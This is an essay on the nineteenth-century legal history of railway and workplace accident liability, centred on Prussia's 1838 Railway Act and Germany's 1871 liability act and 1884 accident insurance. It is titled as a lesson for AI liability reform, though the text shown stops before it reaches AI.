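# What the legal absorption of railway accidents teaches about incremental AI liability reform

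## What the law had to decide when a train or a machine injured someone

Tort law sets out when a person who has suffered harm can make somebody else pay for it. In the early nineteenth century, lawyers in Europe and America mostly started from the premise that a loss stays with the person who suffers it unless that person can show that somebody else was at fault. Steam railways and powered factories then injured people in numbers that nobody had planned for.

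The first intercity passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and railways then spread quickly. Track in the German states grew from 61 kilometres in the mid-1830s to almost 43,000 in 1879, according to Miquel Martín-Casals in *Technological Change and the Development of Liability for Fault*, the introduction to a comparative history of European accident law. In Britain, an average of 1,308 people died and 4,236 were injured on the railways each year between 1872 and 1875, according to Royal Commission figures that Wolfgang Ernst cites in *General introduction*, which opens a companion volume on traffic accidents. More than half of the dead and injured worked for the railways. Prussia and later the German Empire, England, the United States and Japan all had to decide who would pay for casualties like these.

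### Why trains strained the old rules

Carriages had collided for centuries, and courts could deal with those accidents by making the careless driver or his master pay. Ernst traces the trouble with trains partly to the technology itself. A rail or a boiler could fail even when everyone had done the job as well as anybody then knew how, and a rule that requires fault gives the victim of such an accident nothing.

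The size of railway companies caused as much trouble. A stagecoach had one driver, but a railway company had a hierarchy of drivers, signalmen, track workers and managers. An injured person often could not find out whose mistake had caused the crash, and the employee who had made it could rarely afford to pay compensation. The company was the obvious one to sue, but vicarious liability, an employer's duty to answer for the wrongs of its staff, had limits. In some legal systems an employer paid only if it had been careless in choosing or supervising the employee.

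In 1842 a Massachusetts court rejected the claim of an engine driver named Farwell, whose train had derailed because a switchman had left a switch in the wrong position. The court reasoned that workers were better placed than their employer to prevent accidents. John Fabian Witt, in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, points out that Farwell had probably never met the switchman and had no control over him. The court's reasoning fits a railway badly, though it might suit a workshop of five people.

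In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, argued that tort law came from a time of "isolated, ungeneralized wrongs" such as assaults and slanders, while the courts of his day dealt mostly with injuries caused by railroads and factories. Such businesses could estimate the cost of injuries in advance and add it to their prices. Holmes thought the real question was how far the public should insure the people whose work it uses.

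### One crash and four claims

Suppose a train jumps the rails on a curve outside a village. The front carriage overturns and breaks a passenger's leg. A brakeman, who works the brakes by hand from the wagons, falls and loses an arm. The engine slides over a level crossing and hits a pedestrian. Sparks from the chimney set fire to a farmer's wheat. Afterwards nobody can establish whether the cause was a hidden flaw in a rail or a switchman's mistake.

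The crash is invented, but it is representative of the cases courts faced. Ernst stresses that railway accidents never posed a single legal problem, because each kind of victim had a different legal relationship to the company.

A passenger who bought a ticket had a contract with the railway company, and the law had to decide whether the company had promised to carry him safely or only to take reasonable care.

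The brakeman also had a contract, but it counted against him. Courts had to decide whether, by taking the job, he had also accepted its dangers, including the mistakes of a switchman miles down the line.

The pedestrian had no dealings with the company and knew nothing about how it ran the railway. The law had to decide whether she must prove what went wrong inside the company, and how standing too close to the track would affect her claim.

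The farmer's case is unusual because engines throw sparks even when nothing goes wrong. Martín-Casals found that courts generally refused to stop the trains on a landowner's behalf, since the state had authorised the line. That left open whether the authorisation also excused the railway from paying for burned crops.

### Who has to prove what

Under **negligence**, also called fault liability, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. For example, the passenger wins if he can show that the company skipped track inspections that a careful railway would have made. If the company inspected the track properly and the flaw was invisible, he gets nothing.

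A lot then depends on the **burden of proof**, the duty to prove a disputed fact or lose. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person bears this burden. Nobody knows why this train derailed, so the passenger, the brakeman and the pedestrian all risk losing for lack of evidence, even if the company was careless.

**Presumed fault** moves that burden to the company, which pays unless it proves that it was not at fault. Missing inspection records therefore make it harder for the company to defend itself.

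**Strict liability** goes further and makes the company pay for harm its activity causes even if it took reasonable care. The company can usually still escape liability by proving **force majeure** (in English law, an act of God), an outside event so extraordinary that it excuses the defendant. An earthquake that twists the rails just before the train arrives would plausibly qualify. The company can often also escape liability by proving that the victim was to blame.

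The name a court gives a liability rule can be misleading. Italian courts in the 1860s, in cases about spark fires that Martín-Casals describes, sometimes "presumed" the fault of a railway but let the company rebut the presumption only by proving force majeure or the landowner's own negligence. Proof that the company had been careful did not count, so its liability was in fact strict. The Court of Appeal in Munich went further in 1861 and held that running a locomotive is "necessarily a culpable act". It is therefore safer to classify a rule by who wins when the cause is unknown, and who wins when nobody was careless, than by its label.

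Ernst thinks scholars have overrated the contrast between fault and strict liability, because lawmakers can soften or harden either rule with exceptions. He is right about the rules as written. But when a farmer's wheat burns even though the railway did everything properly, the choice of rule decides whether he is compensated, unless the judges stretch the meaning of "fault" as far as the Munich court did.

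### The defences against workers

In England and the United States, a worker who could prove the employer's negligence might still lose, because employers had three standard defences, which the American scholar William Prosser later called the "unholy trinity". In *Framing the Issues*, the economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor (2000) explain all three through one death. In 1916 Jim Hurd, a coal miner in Virginia, stooped to help another man move a piece of track, and a slab of slate fell from the roof and fatally injured him. The company was responsible for keeping that entryway safe, and its own lawyers expected a court to find negligence.

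They could still plead **assumption of risk**, the defence that the worker knew the danger and accepted it with the job. They could argue that Hurd knew mine roofs fall and that his wages already included extra pay for the risk.

The **fellow-servant rule**, which English lawyers called common employment, frees an employer from liability to a worker for an injury caused by a fellow worker. If Hurd had died in his own part of the mine because a colleague was slow to prop up the roof, the company could have used the rule to avoid liability, leaving his family to sue the colleague.

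**Contributory negligence** is the victim's own carelessness. If Hurd had propped the roof badly himself, that alone could have defeated his claim, however careless the company had been. *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* (2021) traces this doctrine to an English case of 1809, *Butterfield v. Forrester*, and describes how courts later added the other two defences because they feared what would follow if workers could recover for each other's mistakes. Contributory negligence also applied outside the workplace, so it could count against the pedestrian at the crossing too. In the nineteenth century it usually defeated the whole claim, but in many countries today it only reduces the payment.

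Under these defences, an injured brakeman had little chance of compensation, whatever caused the crash. If the switchman made a mistake, the fellow-servant rule defeated the brakeman's claim. If the rail had a flaw that nobody could have seen, the claim failed because there was no negligence. A passenger hurt in the same crash could at least recover for the switchman's mistake, provided he could prove it.

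Ernst also reports a finding that about 90 per cent of accidents to railway employees were their own fault. The figure deserves some suspicion, because employers who could blame the victim did not have to pay.

### Two routes of change

Judges changed these rules through **reform by interpretation**, reading an existing general rule more broadly or narrowly than before. Legislatures passed **special statutes**, laws written for one technology or industry that exist alongside the general law of injuries.

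The French Civil Code contained a general sentence about liability for things in a person's keeping. From 1896, after the *Teffaine* case, French courts read it as a rule of liability for any object that causes an injury. In 1902 the Court of Appeal in Toulouse applied it to a railway whose sparks had set fire to crops, although the engine carried equipment to catch sparks and nobody had shown any negligence. Prussia had reached a similar result by statute in 1838, when its Railway Act made companies strictly liable.

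Judges have to wait for somebody to sue, and they may disagree with each other until the highest court settles the question. Martín-Casals found that courts in the same country reached incompatible results on spark fires in the same period, while industry complained about the uncertainty. A statute can be passed early and name the company that must pay, but it covers only what its drafters had in mind.

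Most of this change was incremental. Lawmakers addressed one technology, one class of victim or one defence at a time. Germany is the clearest case. Gert Brüggemeier's *Risk and Strict Liability* (2012) describes how nearly every major new technology there got its own statute: railways, cars, aircraft, energy installations, nuclear power, genetic engineering. Fault liability remained the general rule throughout. Ernst calls this pattern "branching out", and adds that legislators were putting old rules to a new use, since strict liability and shifted burdens of proof had existed long before the railway.

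Incremental reform leaves gaps. When the German Empire passed its railway liability act in 1871, the drafters left out steamships because they considered them already covered by existing rules on shipowners. Those rules made shipowners liable only for their employees' wrongs, which is much narrower than strict liability, and Brüggemeier notes that German law still has no strict liability for steamships. General overhauls, however, have a poor record of getting passed. In the 1930s, people in France, Germany, Spain and Sweden proposed comprehensive no-fault insurance for road accidents. In Ernst's account, legislators never seriously tried to enact such schemes, and the systems that now handle road accidents developed piece by piece.

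The two routes usually mixed. Judges still have to apply a statute, and they may stretch it. The German aviation act of 1922 covered harm that an aircraft caused "by an accident". German courts extended it to damage on the ground from aircraft that merely flew low, as in a 1938 case about silver foxes. Statutes could also add to judge-made law without replacing it. *Development of Common and Employer's Liability Law in Kansas* describes how the state had the old court-made rules, acts on employers' liability and **workers' compensation** (fixed payments for work injuries without proof of fault) all in force at once. The defences an employer could use depended on whether the employer and the worker had each opted into the compensation scheme.

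### How to tell whether a reform worked

Three yardsticks are available for comparing countries, and none is clean.

The easiest measure to apply is the number of years until a rule changed. Sixty-eight years passed between the Farwell decision in 1842 and New York's compensation act of 1910, the first modern one in the United States. But the date of a law is not evidence that anyone received money under it.

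The share of victims who were paid and the amounts they received matter more than court victories, which are a poor guide to either. *Civil Wrongs* (2018), a study of injury suits in Alameda County, California, and in the local federal court between 1880 and 1900, found that plaintiffs won damages in most cases that went to a jury. Most accident victims still got little, because few of them sued and most suits were settled or dropped. Most of the money came from settlements, which were usually modest. Hurd's brother asked the mining company for $8,000, and the family got $2,500. Surveys from several American states, summarised by Fishback and Kantor, suggest that under negligence law about half the families of workers killed on the job received any payment, typically about a year's income.

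Accident rates are the hardest measure to interpret. Fishback and Kantor cite estimates that, after states adopted workers' compensation, accident rates fell in manufacturing and rose in coal mining. American reformers had expected workplaces to become safer, because an employer that has to pay for every injury has more reason to prevent injuries. Fishback and Kantor object that employers already had some reason to be careful under negligence law, since a better accident record could earn them cheaper insurance, and that workers with better cover might take less care themselves.

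## Prussia's Railway Act of 1838: strict liability written before the network existed

Prussia wrote the first liability rule for railways when it had almost no railways. In 1838 the kingdom depended mainly on farming, and Brüggemeier reports that it had a single line, the 34 kilometres between Berlin and Potsdam. According to Martín-Casals, the Railway Act came four days after the first Prussian line opened.

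The act covered accident liability this early because it was mainly a licensing law, setting the terms on which private companies could build and run railways. The companies needed unbroken strips of land, which the state obtained for them by expropriation, forcing owners to sell. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German scholar of Roman law, advised on the bill and saw strict liability as a fair return for that privilege. He argued that if people living beside the track also had to bear the damage, they would suffer a further expropriation, this time without compensation.

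Politics probably helped. John Kleeberg, a historian whom Martín-Casals quotes, calls the act "a law designed to benefit the landowning Junkers", the Prussian landed nobility. Martín-Casals finds it too simple to explain a country's liability rules by whether landowners or railways had more power. Landowners later lost most of their cases in Prussia, which supports his view. I would guess that the lack of a network mattered too, because a country with one short line has few railway owners to object.

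### Section 25, piece by piece

Under section 25, the railway company must pay for all damage that people and goods suffer during transport by rail, and for damage to "other persons and their goods". It can avoid liability only by proving that the injured person was at fault or that an unavoidable external event caused the damage. The dangerous nature of the railway does not count as such an event.

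The victim's claim is against the company itself, so he does not have to identify the switchman or driver who made the mistake. He also does not have to prove that anyone made a mistake.

The drafters were mainly concerned with passengers and freight customers. Brüggemeier finds that they never made clear whom they meant by "other persons", beyond people hurt in accidents such as those at level crossings. That vagueness later gave the courts wide latitude to interpret the term.

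The company bears the burden of proof on both defences, so it pays whenever the cause stays unknown. The external-event defence also requires a cause outside the railway. A hidden flaw in a rail may be unavoidable, but the rail is part of the company's own works, so on a natural reading the flaw is no excuse.

The victim's own fault was a much better defence. According to Martín-Casals, the slightest carelessness by the victim defeated the whole claim.

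Without the sentence about danger, a company could have called every spark fire an unavoidable event, and the farmer would have lost, as he would under ordinary fault liability.

Yu Min's *プロイセン鉄道事業法25条による責任の基本原則を探索せよ*, a Japanese-language study of section 25 as a model for Chinese law, takes "dangerous nature" to refer to the whole operation from the moment a train starts until it stops, including defects in the equipment and in the company's organisation, rather than to speed. Yu points out that Prussian trains then ran at only about 30 kilometres an hour. Brüggemeier found that the courts applied the rule to horse-drawn vehicles as well as steam trains.

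### Presumed fault and Savigny's opinion

The minister in charge had originally planned a milder rule of presumed fault. The Prussian State Council, which advised the king on legislation, asked Savigny for a written opinion, and Brüggemeier credits that opinion with much of the change to strict liability.

Yu reports that Savigny and the justice minister, Heinrich Gottlob von Mühler, both wanted to spare victims from having to prove fault when they could not. A presumption of fault would have mostly achieved this, but not for fires started by sparks. Savigny argued that when sparks set fire to a field, often nobody is at fault and nobody could have prevented the damage. A careful company would then rebut the presumption, and the farmer would go unpaid.

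Savigny's model for passengers was a Roman rule about two thousand years old, and he treated the railway as a kind of innkeeper. The rule made ship carriers, innkeepers and stable keepers liable for the goods their guests brought with them, even if no one had been careless, unless an act of God caused the loss. Martín-Casals describes the old liability as covering injuries to travellers, while Brüggemeier limits it to their goods. If Brüggemeier is right, extending it to passengers' injuries was a large step, and extending it to pedestrians who had never bought a ticket was a larger one.

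Savigny had shown little interest in liability without fault in his academic work, and he did not want to extend it to industry in general. He therefore had to explain why factories and steamboats, which also used dangerous machines, should stay under the fault rule. He argued that a railway, by its nature, cannot take the preventive measures open to other businesses because its tracks cover vast distances. This is a decent argument for fields along the line, but it is weaker for a passenger in a carriage or a worker next to a boiler, whose danger has nothing to do with the length of the track.

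### Was it really strict liability?

Under section 25, the victim won even when the cause was unknown or nobody had been careless, so the rule was strict in effect. Scholars still disagree about how to classify it and how new it was.

Brüggemeier calls the 1838 act's liability rule an unrebuttable presumption of fault, meaning that the law still treated the company or its staff as having done something wrong but did not allow evidence to the contrary. He notes that German lawyers had no general concept of strict liability for technical risks until around 1900, and that the official reasons for the imperial act of 1871, which took over the same basic approach, refer to presumed fault. He dates the modern form of German strict liability to the car act of 1909, which dropped both the innkeeper model and any reference to fault.

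Whether the liability was classed as fault-based or strict may have affected how much victims received. Austria's railway act of 1869 expressly presumed the company's fault in every case and let victims claim for non-financial harm such as pain. Brüggemeier suggests that these provisions are connected, because if the liability counts as a form of fault, the general rules on damages for wrongdoing apply to it. Germany's 1871 act did not mention pain and suffering.

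Scholars disagree more sharply about whether the 1838 rule was new. Martina Eckardt's *The evolution of the German tort law in the 19th century* treats law as evolving by trial and error, and calls the rule a complete break with centuries of liability based on negligence. Ernst thinks this kind of claim is plainly wrong as history. In his account, German railway victims benefited because courts and legislators used familiar tools to change the burden of proof.

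I think Ernst is right about the legal tools, since Savigny's borrowing from innkeepers' liability is well documented. Eckardt is right on the narrower point that the old carriers' liability protected customers, whereas section 25 gave similar protection to strangers.

### Workers in, neighbours out

During the drafting, officials who mentioned railway workers at all saw them as people who might cause accidents, and whose mistakes the company should answer for. Nobody planned to protect them. But the words "other persons" also fit a worker hurt during transport, and Prussian courts read the section that way and let injured workers claim, contrary to what the legislator intended. This mattered because employees accounted for 76 per cent of all injuries in railway accidents between 1851 and 1879, according to German studies that Ernst cites.

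Savigny had wanted section 25 to cover the damage that trains do in ordinary running, including sparks and vibration, but the courts rejected claims from neighbouring landowners who had been through expropriation or had a contract with the railway. A farmer who sold a strip of his field for the track, for example, could have asked for a price that covered future fires, so the courts treated the matter as closed. Brüggemeier sees this as an early version of the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that parties who can bargain with each other can settle such damage in the price. The argument is less convincing for a forced sale, where the owner could not refuse.

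Other doctrines, including contributory negligence, had a similar effect, and Martín-Casals reports that the courts rejected most claims over sparks. A law that supposedly served the Junkers thus did less for landowners and more for brakemen than its drafters intended.

Claimants who won did not always receive much money, because the courts excluded consequential damage, meaning losses that follow from the injury, such as lost profit. For a brakeman who had lost an arm, lost wages were most of the harm. NPRI's *How a Prussian Junker's power obsessions framed modern work-comp systems*, a polemical account from a Nevada think tank that draws on Kleeberg, reports a run of rulings in favour of workers in the early 1870s. It says the new Supreme Commercial Court held in 1872 that railways must make up lost earnings, and in 1873 that a company could no longer use the worker's own carelessness as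 a defence. Brüggemeier, however, finds that the victim's carelessness continued to defeat claims for railway injuries until 1900, so the 1873 ruling may have been narrower than the think tank suggests.

Yu found no decisions under section 25 that reduced a victim's damages because of his own fault, even after asking the Austrian tort scholar Helmut Koziol for help. Yu infers that only very serious fault by the victim counted. The simpler explanation is that the defence was all-or-nothing, so even slight carelessness defeated the whole claim and left no damages to reduce.

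### Signing the protection away

Section 25 did not prevent **contracting out**, in which a passenger or worker gives up the right to claim by contract. This gap did more damage than any of these readings. Brüggemeier blames the Roman model, in which a contract could also override the carrier's liability. Railway companies routinely put waivers into their contracts with passengers. Once the courts had let workers claim, the companies put waivers into employment contracts too and, according to NPRI, made signing a condition of getting the job.

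Some railways ran relief funds, so workers who signed were not always left with nothing. In 1843 the ministers of finance and the interior decided that support and burial funds for railway staff did not need ministerial approval. Frantz's *Die Haftpflicht der Eisenbahn-, Bergbau- und Fabrik-Unternehmer* (1873), a German commentary on the imperial liability act, mentions the decision and praises such funds. But a relief fund pays only what its rules provide, which may be much less than the harm.

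Whether a waiver worked also depended on where in Prussia the claim arose. The Rhineland still used the French civil code, and its courts refused to enforce clauses that limited this kind of statutory liability, holding that they were contrary to the public interest and good morals. A waiver that was enforceable against a brakeman in Berlin could therefore be unenforceable in Cologne.

The legislature closed the gap in two steps, securing protection for goods eight years before it did so for passengers. Brüggemeier credits the General German Commercial Code of 1861 with ending waivers in transport contracts, but the government's reasons for the 1871 act, which Frantz reprints, show that the relevant article covered only the transport of goods.

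The protection for people came with a Prussian act of 3 May 1869, a single article that Frantz prints in full. It barred railways from excluding or limiting their liability "in advance" for injuries to passengers or other persons, whether by printed conditions or special agreement, and made any such term void. Austria had passed a similar ban two months earlier, and Brüggemeier thinks the Prussians probably copied it. The NPRI account credits the 1871 act with ending the waivers, but the text of the 1869 act shows that Prussia had already banned them for its railways.

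The 1869 ban covered only agreements made "in advance", so a worker could not give up his claim before an accident but could still settle it afterwards. The 1871 act repeated the phrase, and Frantz called its omission from one journal's printing of the act a very significant misprint. The 1869 ban also applied only to injured people, so it did not cover a landowner's agreement about crops.

### The village derailment in Prussia

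Put the invented derailment in Prussia in 1865, with the cause still unknown.

The company has to pay the passenger with the broken leg because it cannot prove that an outside event derailed the train. But if his ticket contained a waiver, he probably gets nothing, because the Commercial Code protected only freight from such waivers.

The brakeman is in a similar position, and a much better one than Farwell was in Massachusetts. As the Prussian courts read the section, neither a switchman's mistake nor a flawed rail is an external event, so the brakeman wins. But he has most likely signed a waiver to get the job.

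The pedestrian at the crossing does best because she has signed no contract with the railway. The company's main defence is to show that she stood too close to the track or ignored a warning, since even slight carelessness defeats her whole claim.

If the farmer sold the railway land for its track, a court will probably reject his claim. If he never dealt with the company and nobody can fault him for where he stacked his wheat, section 25 covers him.

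If the crash had happened in the summer of 1869, the waivers signed by the passenger and the brakeman would have been void. The legal position of the pedestrian and the farmer would not have changed.

### The network grew anyway

Prussia had almost 27,000 kilometres of track by 1879, well over half of the German total. Brüggemeier concludes that section 25 did not hinder the rapid growth of the network, which counts against the view that strict liability must stifle a young industry. But for the first thirty years the companies could contract out of much of their liability, and the courts rejected most spark claims, so the network grew under a milder rule than section 25 prescribed. Nobody can say how fast it would have grown if the companies had paid in full, or without section 25.

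The evidence on safety is thinner. Lüdtke's *Eisenbahnfahren und Eisenbahnbau* quotes the Saxon railway engineer Max Maria von Weber, who wrote in the mid-1870s that nothing, not even walking, was safer than riding in an upholstered German railway carriage. Weber pointed to Prussian statistics showing nearly 35 million passengers a year, about 1.2 times the kingdom's population. But he worked in the industry he was praising, and he counted passengers, while most of the injured were employees.

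Even if Prussian trains were safe, section 25 would not be the only reason, because the state also regulated railways directly. In 1841 the Regierung zu Düsseldorf, a Prussian district government, used its powers under another section of the Railway Act to issue police rules for the line from Düsseldorf to Elberfeld. The rules required the company to keep the track safe at all times and expressly left its liability for accidents unchanged.

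### Similar results elsewhere

Bavaria had no section 25, so its judges had to work with fault. In 1853 the Court of Appeal in Munich ordered a railway to pay for a fire, reasoning that sparks could escape only if an employee had been negligent or the precautions were inadequate. The court was still inferring that someone had failed, even if the evidence was thin. In 1861 it ruled that running a locomotive is culpable in itself, so it no longer needed to infer a specific failing, and a railway was liable however careful it had been.

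German courts also found a less strained basis for compensation in property law. Since a landowner could not stop an authorised railway, the courts gave him money instead, as if the state had expropriated him. An 1859 decision held that neither the authorisation nor the use of the best available spark-catching equipment was a defence. In 1886 the Imperial Court awarded damages on this basis while expressly finding the railway not at fault. The Munich theory had been abandoned by then, but farmers did not need it. Property law helped only people whose land was damaged, not injured passengers or brakemen.

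Other legislatures followed the Prussian approach. Austria's act of 5 March 1869 covered death and bodily injury. The Swiss act of 1 July 1875 also covered funiculars and boats on inland waters. Swiss steamboat passengers therefore had a protection that Savigny had argued against and German law never provided.

The new German Empire extended the Prussian approach to all its railways in 1871, but only for people who were killed or injured. A Prussian farmer whose wheat burned still had to sue under section 25, which stayed in force for property damage until 1940. In 1906 the Imperial Court confirmed that the old all-or-nothing defence still applied to such claims, six years after the new Civil Code had replaced it for injured people.

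## Germany from 1871 to 1914: a liability act, then compulsory accident insurance

Prussia's railway law did nothing for mine and factory workers, and a series of mine disasters soon drew attention to this gap. Guinnane and Streb (2012), in *Incentives that Saved Lives*, count 101 deaths from a shaft collapse in a Saxon coal mine in 1867. They also count 99 deaths from firedamp (methane) explosions at the Neu-Iserlohn mine in the Ruhr in 1869, and then 340 more at two Saxon mines, Segen Gottes and Neue Hoffnung, the same year.

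Miners had the Knappschaften, old mutual funds that paid for medical care and disability pensions, although many people thought the pensions too small. Workers in other industries had nothing comparable. The public was angriest that the families of the dead could claim nothing from the employer and had to apply for poor relief. Local taxpayers funded that relief, and industrial firms paid only a small share of the taxes. Military leaders objected that the accidents were killing and maiming potential soldiers.

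### One act with two rules

The jurist Julius Baron described the new law's origins in *Die Haftpflichtfrage*, a volume of expert opinions published in 1880 by the Verein für Socialpolitik, an association of economists and social reformers. In early 1868 parliament received a petition about injuries in factories and mines and on railways and ships. Prussia proposed a law for railways and mines only. The Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, added quarries, pits and factories, but ships remained excluded.

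Section 1 of the Imperial Liability Act of 7 June 1871 required a railway company to pay for any death or injury in its operations unless it proved an act of God or the victim's own fault. Brüggemeier notes that injured people could now claim lost earnings and that the dependants of the dead could claim an annuity, with no ceiling on either.

Section 2 covered mines, quarries, pits and factories. Their owners had to pay only if the victim proved that a manager or supervisor had been at fault. A mistake by an ordinary fellow worker did not make the owner liable.

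Even section 2 offered more than the general law. Before 1871, an owner who ran his works himself was liable for his own carelessness, but one who hired a manager was usually not liable for the manager's. Baron thought this favoured large firms over small ones and wondered whether some owners hired managers to avoid liability. The drafters did not copy French law, still in force west of the Rhine, which went much further than section 2 and made employers liable for the faults of any employee on the job.

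Brüggemeier reports that reformers wanted to extend the railway rule to other dangerous industries and that heavy industry defeated them. According to NPRI, the Reichstag came close to including mines.

The government gave two reasons for treating railways differently. It argued that careful operation could prevent most serious railway accidents, so an accident was itself a sign of fault, and that railway workers mainly followed regulations and orders and had little independence. Baron suggested a further reason, that passengers could not be expected to prove what went wrong because they knew nothing about how a railway ran, and legislators did not want to treat railway workers worse than passengers.

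None of this explains very well why a miner should have to prove fault, since he also followed orders and had little say over the pit's ventilation. Cost is a more plausible explanation. Baron thought it obvious that a mine owner could not afford to pay for every firedamp explosion.

The families of disaster victims therefore gained little from the act. After an explosion like the one at Neu-Iserlohn, they had to prove that a manager had caused it, when many possible witnesses were dead. Baron admitted that some accidents destroyed so much that proof was impossible, but he did not think this justified presuming fault.

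### Few lawsuits, small settlements

In August 1877 the Prussian district government in Düsseldorf told the trade minister that the act was "illusory in most cases" because the worker had to prove fault. Injured workers had neither the knowledge nor the money for a long lawsuit, so very few sued. Most accepted a small settlement, and many got nothing. The district government thought that only the accident insurance companies had benefited.

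These companies owed much of their business to the act, because employers wanted cover for their new liability. Section 4 also let employers deduct a worker's insurance payout from the damages they owed, as long as they had paid at least a third of the premiums. In *Ein sozialrechtlicher Quantensprung* (2017), the German law professor Maximilian Fuchs describes the outcome as disappointing and says the insurers generally paid damages only after losing a lawsuit. Baron's informants thought that without the insurers, employers would often have admitted liability and paid voluntarily. A factory inspector in Pomerania complained in 1876 that even when the insurer paid, employers sometimes kept all or part of the money.

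The list of industries in section 2 was also hard to apply, because the act did not define "factory". The Reichstag voted in one reading of the bill to treat every industrial installation as a factory, but it reversed this in the next reading and left the question to the courts. The Supreme Commercial Court held that whether a brewery was a factory depended on its size. A brickworks was a factory if it was run on a large scale, even as a sideline to a farm. The act covered breaking stone in a quarry but not breaking it to build a tunnel.

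Railways had similar borderline cases. The company was not liable under section 1 if a worker was hurt while unloading a stationary wagon, but it was liable if a locomotive bumped the wagon and set it moving.

In Baron's best example, section 2 protected a man who carried grain and flour in a steam mill. It did not protect the farmhand who cut the grain or the carter who took the flour to the bakers, although all three were equally poor.

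Employers disliked the act too. Many complained that judges sided too readily with workers and awarded unreasonable sums. Louis Baare, who ran a large mining and steel company in Bochum, wrote in April 1880 that a lawsuit had become a gamble that left the worker either "a pensioner" or "a beggar". These complaints are compatible with the Düsseldorf report, since a few large awards could alarm employers even if most injured workers never went to court.

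### The argument over what should come next

By 1880 almost everyone in the debate wanted to extend the liability act. The Verein für Socialpolitik had hoped its volume would include opinions on German law from several points of view, but only Baron's was ready in time. The volume also includes a survey of other views by the association's late secretary, Adolf Held, so it is a good guide to the proposals but does not represent the sides evenly.

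Most speakers in the Reichstag in 1878 wanted to add more dangerous trades to the list. A year later, August Bebel, a Social Democrat, wanted to include every employer. Two deputies from big industry agreed. One of them, Friedrich Hammacher, argued that no trade is dangerous in itself, because fishing or mining can be deadly in one place and harmless in another.

Baron also wanted the act to cover all employment, except for people who worked in their own homes. He pointed out that the legislators of 1871 had meant to list every dangerous industry and had clearly failed in less than ten years, and he saw no reason to expect a second list to be better. He also argued that the danger of a trade affects how many accidents happen but should not change how the law treats each one, since a worker who loses a hand in a safe trade is no better off than one who loses it in a dangerous trade.

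The deputies disagreed more about the burden of proof, but they agreed that whoever has to prove the case generally bears the loss. The Social Democrats wanted to extend the railway rule to every industry the act covered. Every other party refused, although most wanted to make it somewhat easier for workers to prove their case. Georg von Hertling of the Centre Party proposed making the outcome depend on whether the employer had installed the safety equipment the trade code required. By early 1880 he had largely dropped this idea, except for mining, because he thought the courts were already handling proof well enough.

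Baron opposed a general presumption of fault. He thought that workers caused many accidents themselves, and that a presumption would in effect introduce liability for pure accident. He preferred to improve the evidence by having the police investigate every serious accident at once and requiring employers to report them. Saxony had required employers since 1878 to report deaths immediately and to report within four days any injury that kept a worker off the job for more than 72 hours.

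Another proposal was to make employers insure their workers and drop liability altogether. Its supporters, Bebel among them, pointed out that a small employer could not pay for a serious accident. Economists now call such a defendant judgment-proof. Baron objected that officials would have to interfere constantly in small businesses to enforce the duty to insure. Hertling argued that insurance would weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, which he thought was the chief merit of the liability act.

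### Bismarck chooses insurance

In early 1880, officials in the Imperial Office of the Interior, led on this subject by Theodor Lohmann, drafted a reform of the liability act. Bismarck rejected it and turned to the Central Association of German Industrialists. Baare answered with a draft law for a workers' accident insurance fund, which Fuchs treats as the turning point. At a meeting in August 1880, Bismarck ordered the officials to prepare a bill modeled on Baare's draft. He wanted smaller payments to more people, and he wanted the state to run the insurance.

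The dispute over how to organise and finance the scheme lasted until 1884, and Bismarck had to give up both the state insurance institution and the subsidy from the Empire that he wanted. The act of 6 July 1884 instead made employers in related industries form mutual associations, called Berufsgenossenschaften, which collected contributions from their members and paid the benefits. Workers paid nothing to these associations. A new regulator, the Imperial Insurance Office, supervised the associations.

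The act covered workers in mines, saltworks, quarries, shipyards, factories and steelworks, along with salaried staff in those industries who earned up to 2,000 marks a year. Like the 1871 act, it applied at first to a list of dangerous industries, but between 1885 and 1887 legislators passed further acts for farming, construction, seafaring and other occupations. Guinnane and Streb report almost 3 million insured workers in 1885 and 9.2 million in 1914.

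An injured worker no longer had to prove anyone's fault, and his own carelessness did not count against him. The benefits depended on his earnings:

| Situation | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|
| Permanent total disability | two thirds of earnings |
| Widow, until she remarried | 20% of the dead man's earnings |
| Each child, until age 15 | 15% of the dead man's earnings |
| Widow and children together | at most 60% of the dead man's earnings |

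For example, a miner who earned 900 marks a year and could never work again received 600 marks a year. If he died and left a widow and three children, their shares came to 585 marks, but the ceiling reduced this to 540.

For the first 13 weeks after an accident, the worker relied on his health insurance fund, which his own contributions helped to finance. The employers' associations paid only after that.

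In return, the worker lost the right to sue his employer unless a criminal court had found that the employer caused the accident intentionally. The association, however, could recover its costs from an employer who had acted intentionally or had neglected the special care that his trade required.

Labour groups liked the new system because it removed the question of fault, and employers liked it because the costs were limited and predictable. Guinnane and Streb describe it as strict liability with capped payments.

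Compulsory insurance left some injured railway workers worse off. Under section 1 of the 1871 act, a railwayman injured through the company's operations could claim his full lost earnings. Once the insurance covered railway workers too, he received at most two thirds of those earnings and could not sue for the rest. He gained mainly if the accident was his own fault, because his claim under section 1 would then have failed. Passengers and pedestrians kept their claims under section 1.

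### 182 marks against 500

In 1882 a private insurer, the Leipziger Unfallbank, paid more than 500 marks per accident under the old law. Adolf Lehr, a contemporary writer on the liability act, calculated that one employers' association spent about 182 marks per accident in 1886. Guinnane and Streb think the ban on lawsuits reduced spending per accident. They infer that insured German firms had compensated most accident victims before 1884, because otherwise average spending per accident should have risen, as it did in the United States when states adopted workers' compensation.

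The Düsseldorf report suggests the opposite, but the two figures do not settle the matter. If the private insurer usually paid only after losing in court, its average left out everyone who never sued and probably reflected the more serious injuries. The association paid without a lawsuit, so its figure also included accidents for which nobody would have sued. It paid pensions year by year, so its spending in 1886, its first full year, includes only the first instalments of pensions that might last decades. A court award may have covered many years at once. Guinnane and Streb say they have no information on compensation before 1884 and cannot make a proper comparison.

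Both figures fit Bismarck's formula of smaller payments for more people, but they do not show how much the typical victim gained or lost.

### Who paid when a factory had an accident

The act was also supposed to reduce accidents. In 1914 there were 9.7 accidents per 1,000 insured workers, more than twice the rate when the system began. Railways had the highest rate of any sector, at 19.7. Guinnane and Streb blame much of the increase on how the associations divided their costs.

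Each association sorted its members' plants into risk classes and gave each class a number. The smelting and rolling mill association of Rhineland-Westphalia, for instance, had six classes in 1886, ranging from 25 for lime works to 100 for iron bridge construction. Each firm paid a share of the association's costs in proportion to its wage bill multiplied by its risk number, regardless of how many accidents it had had.

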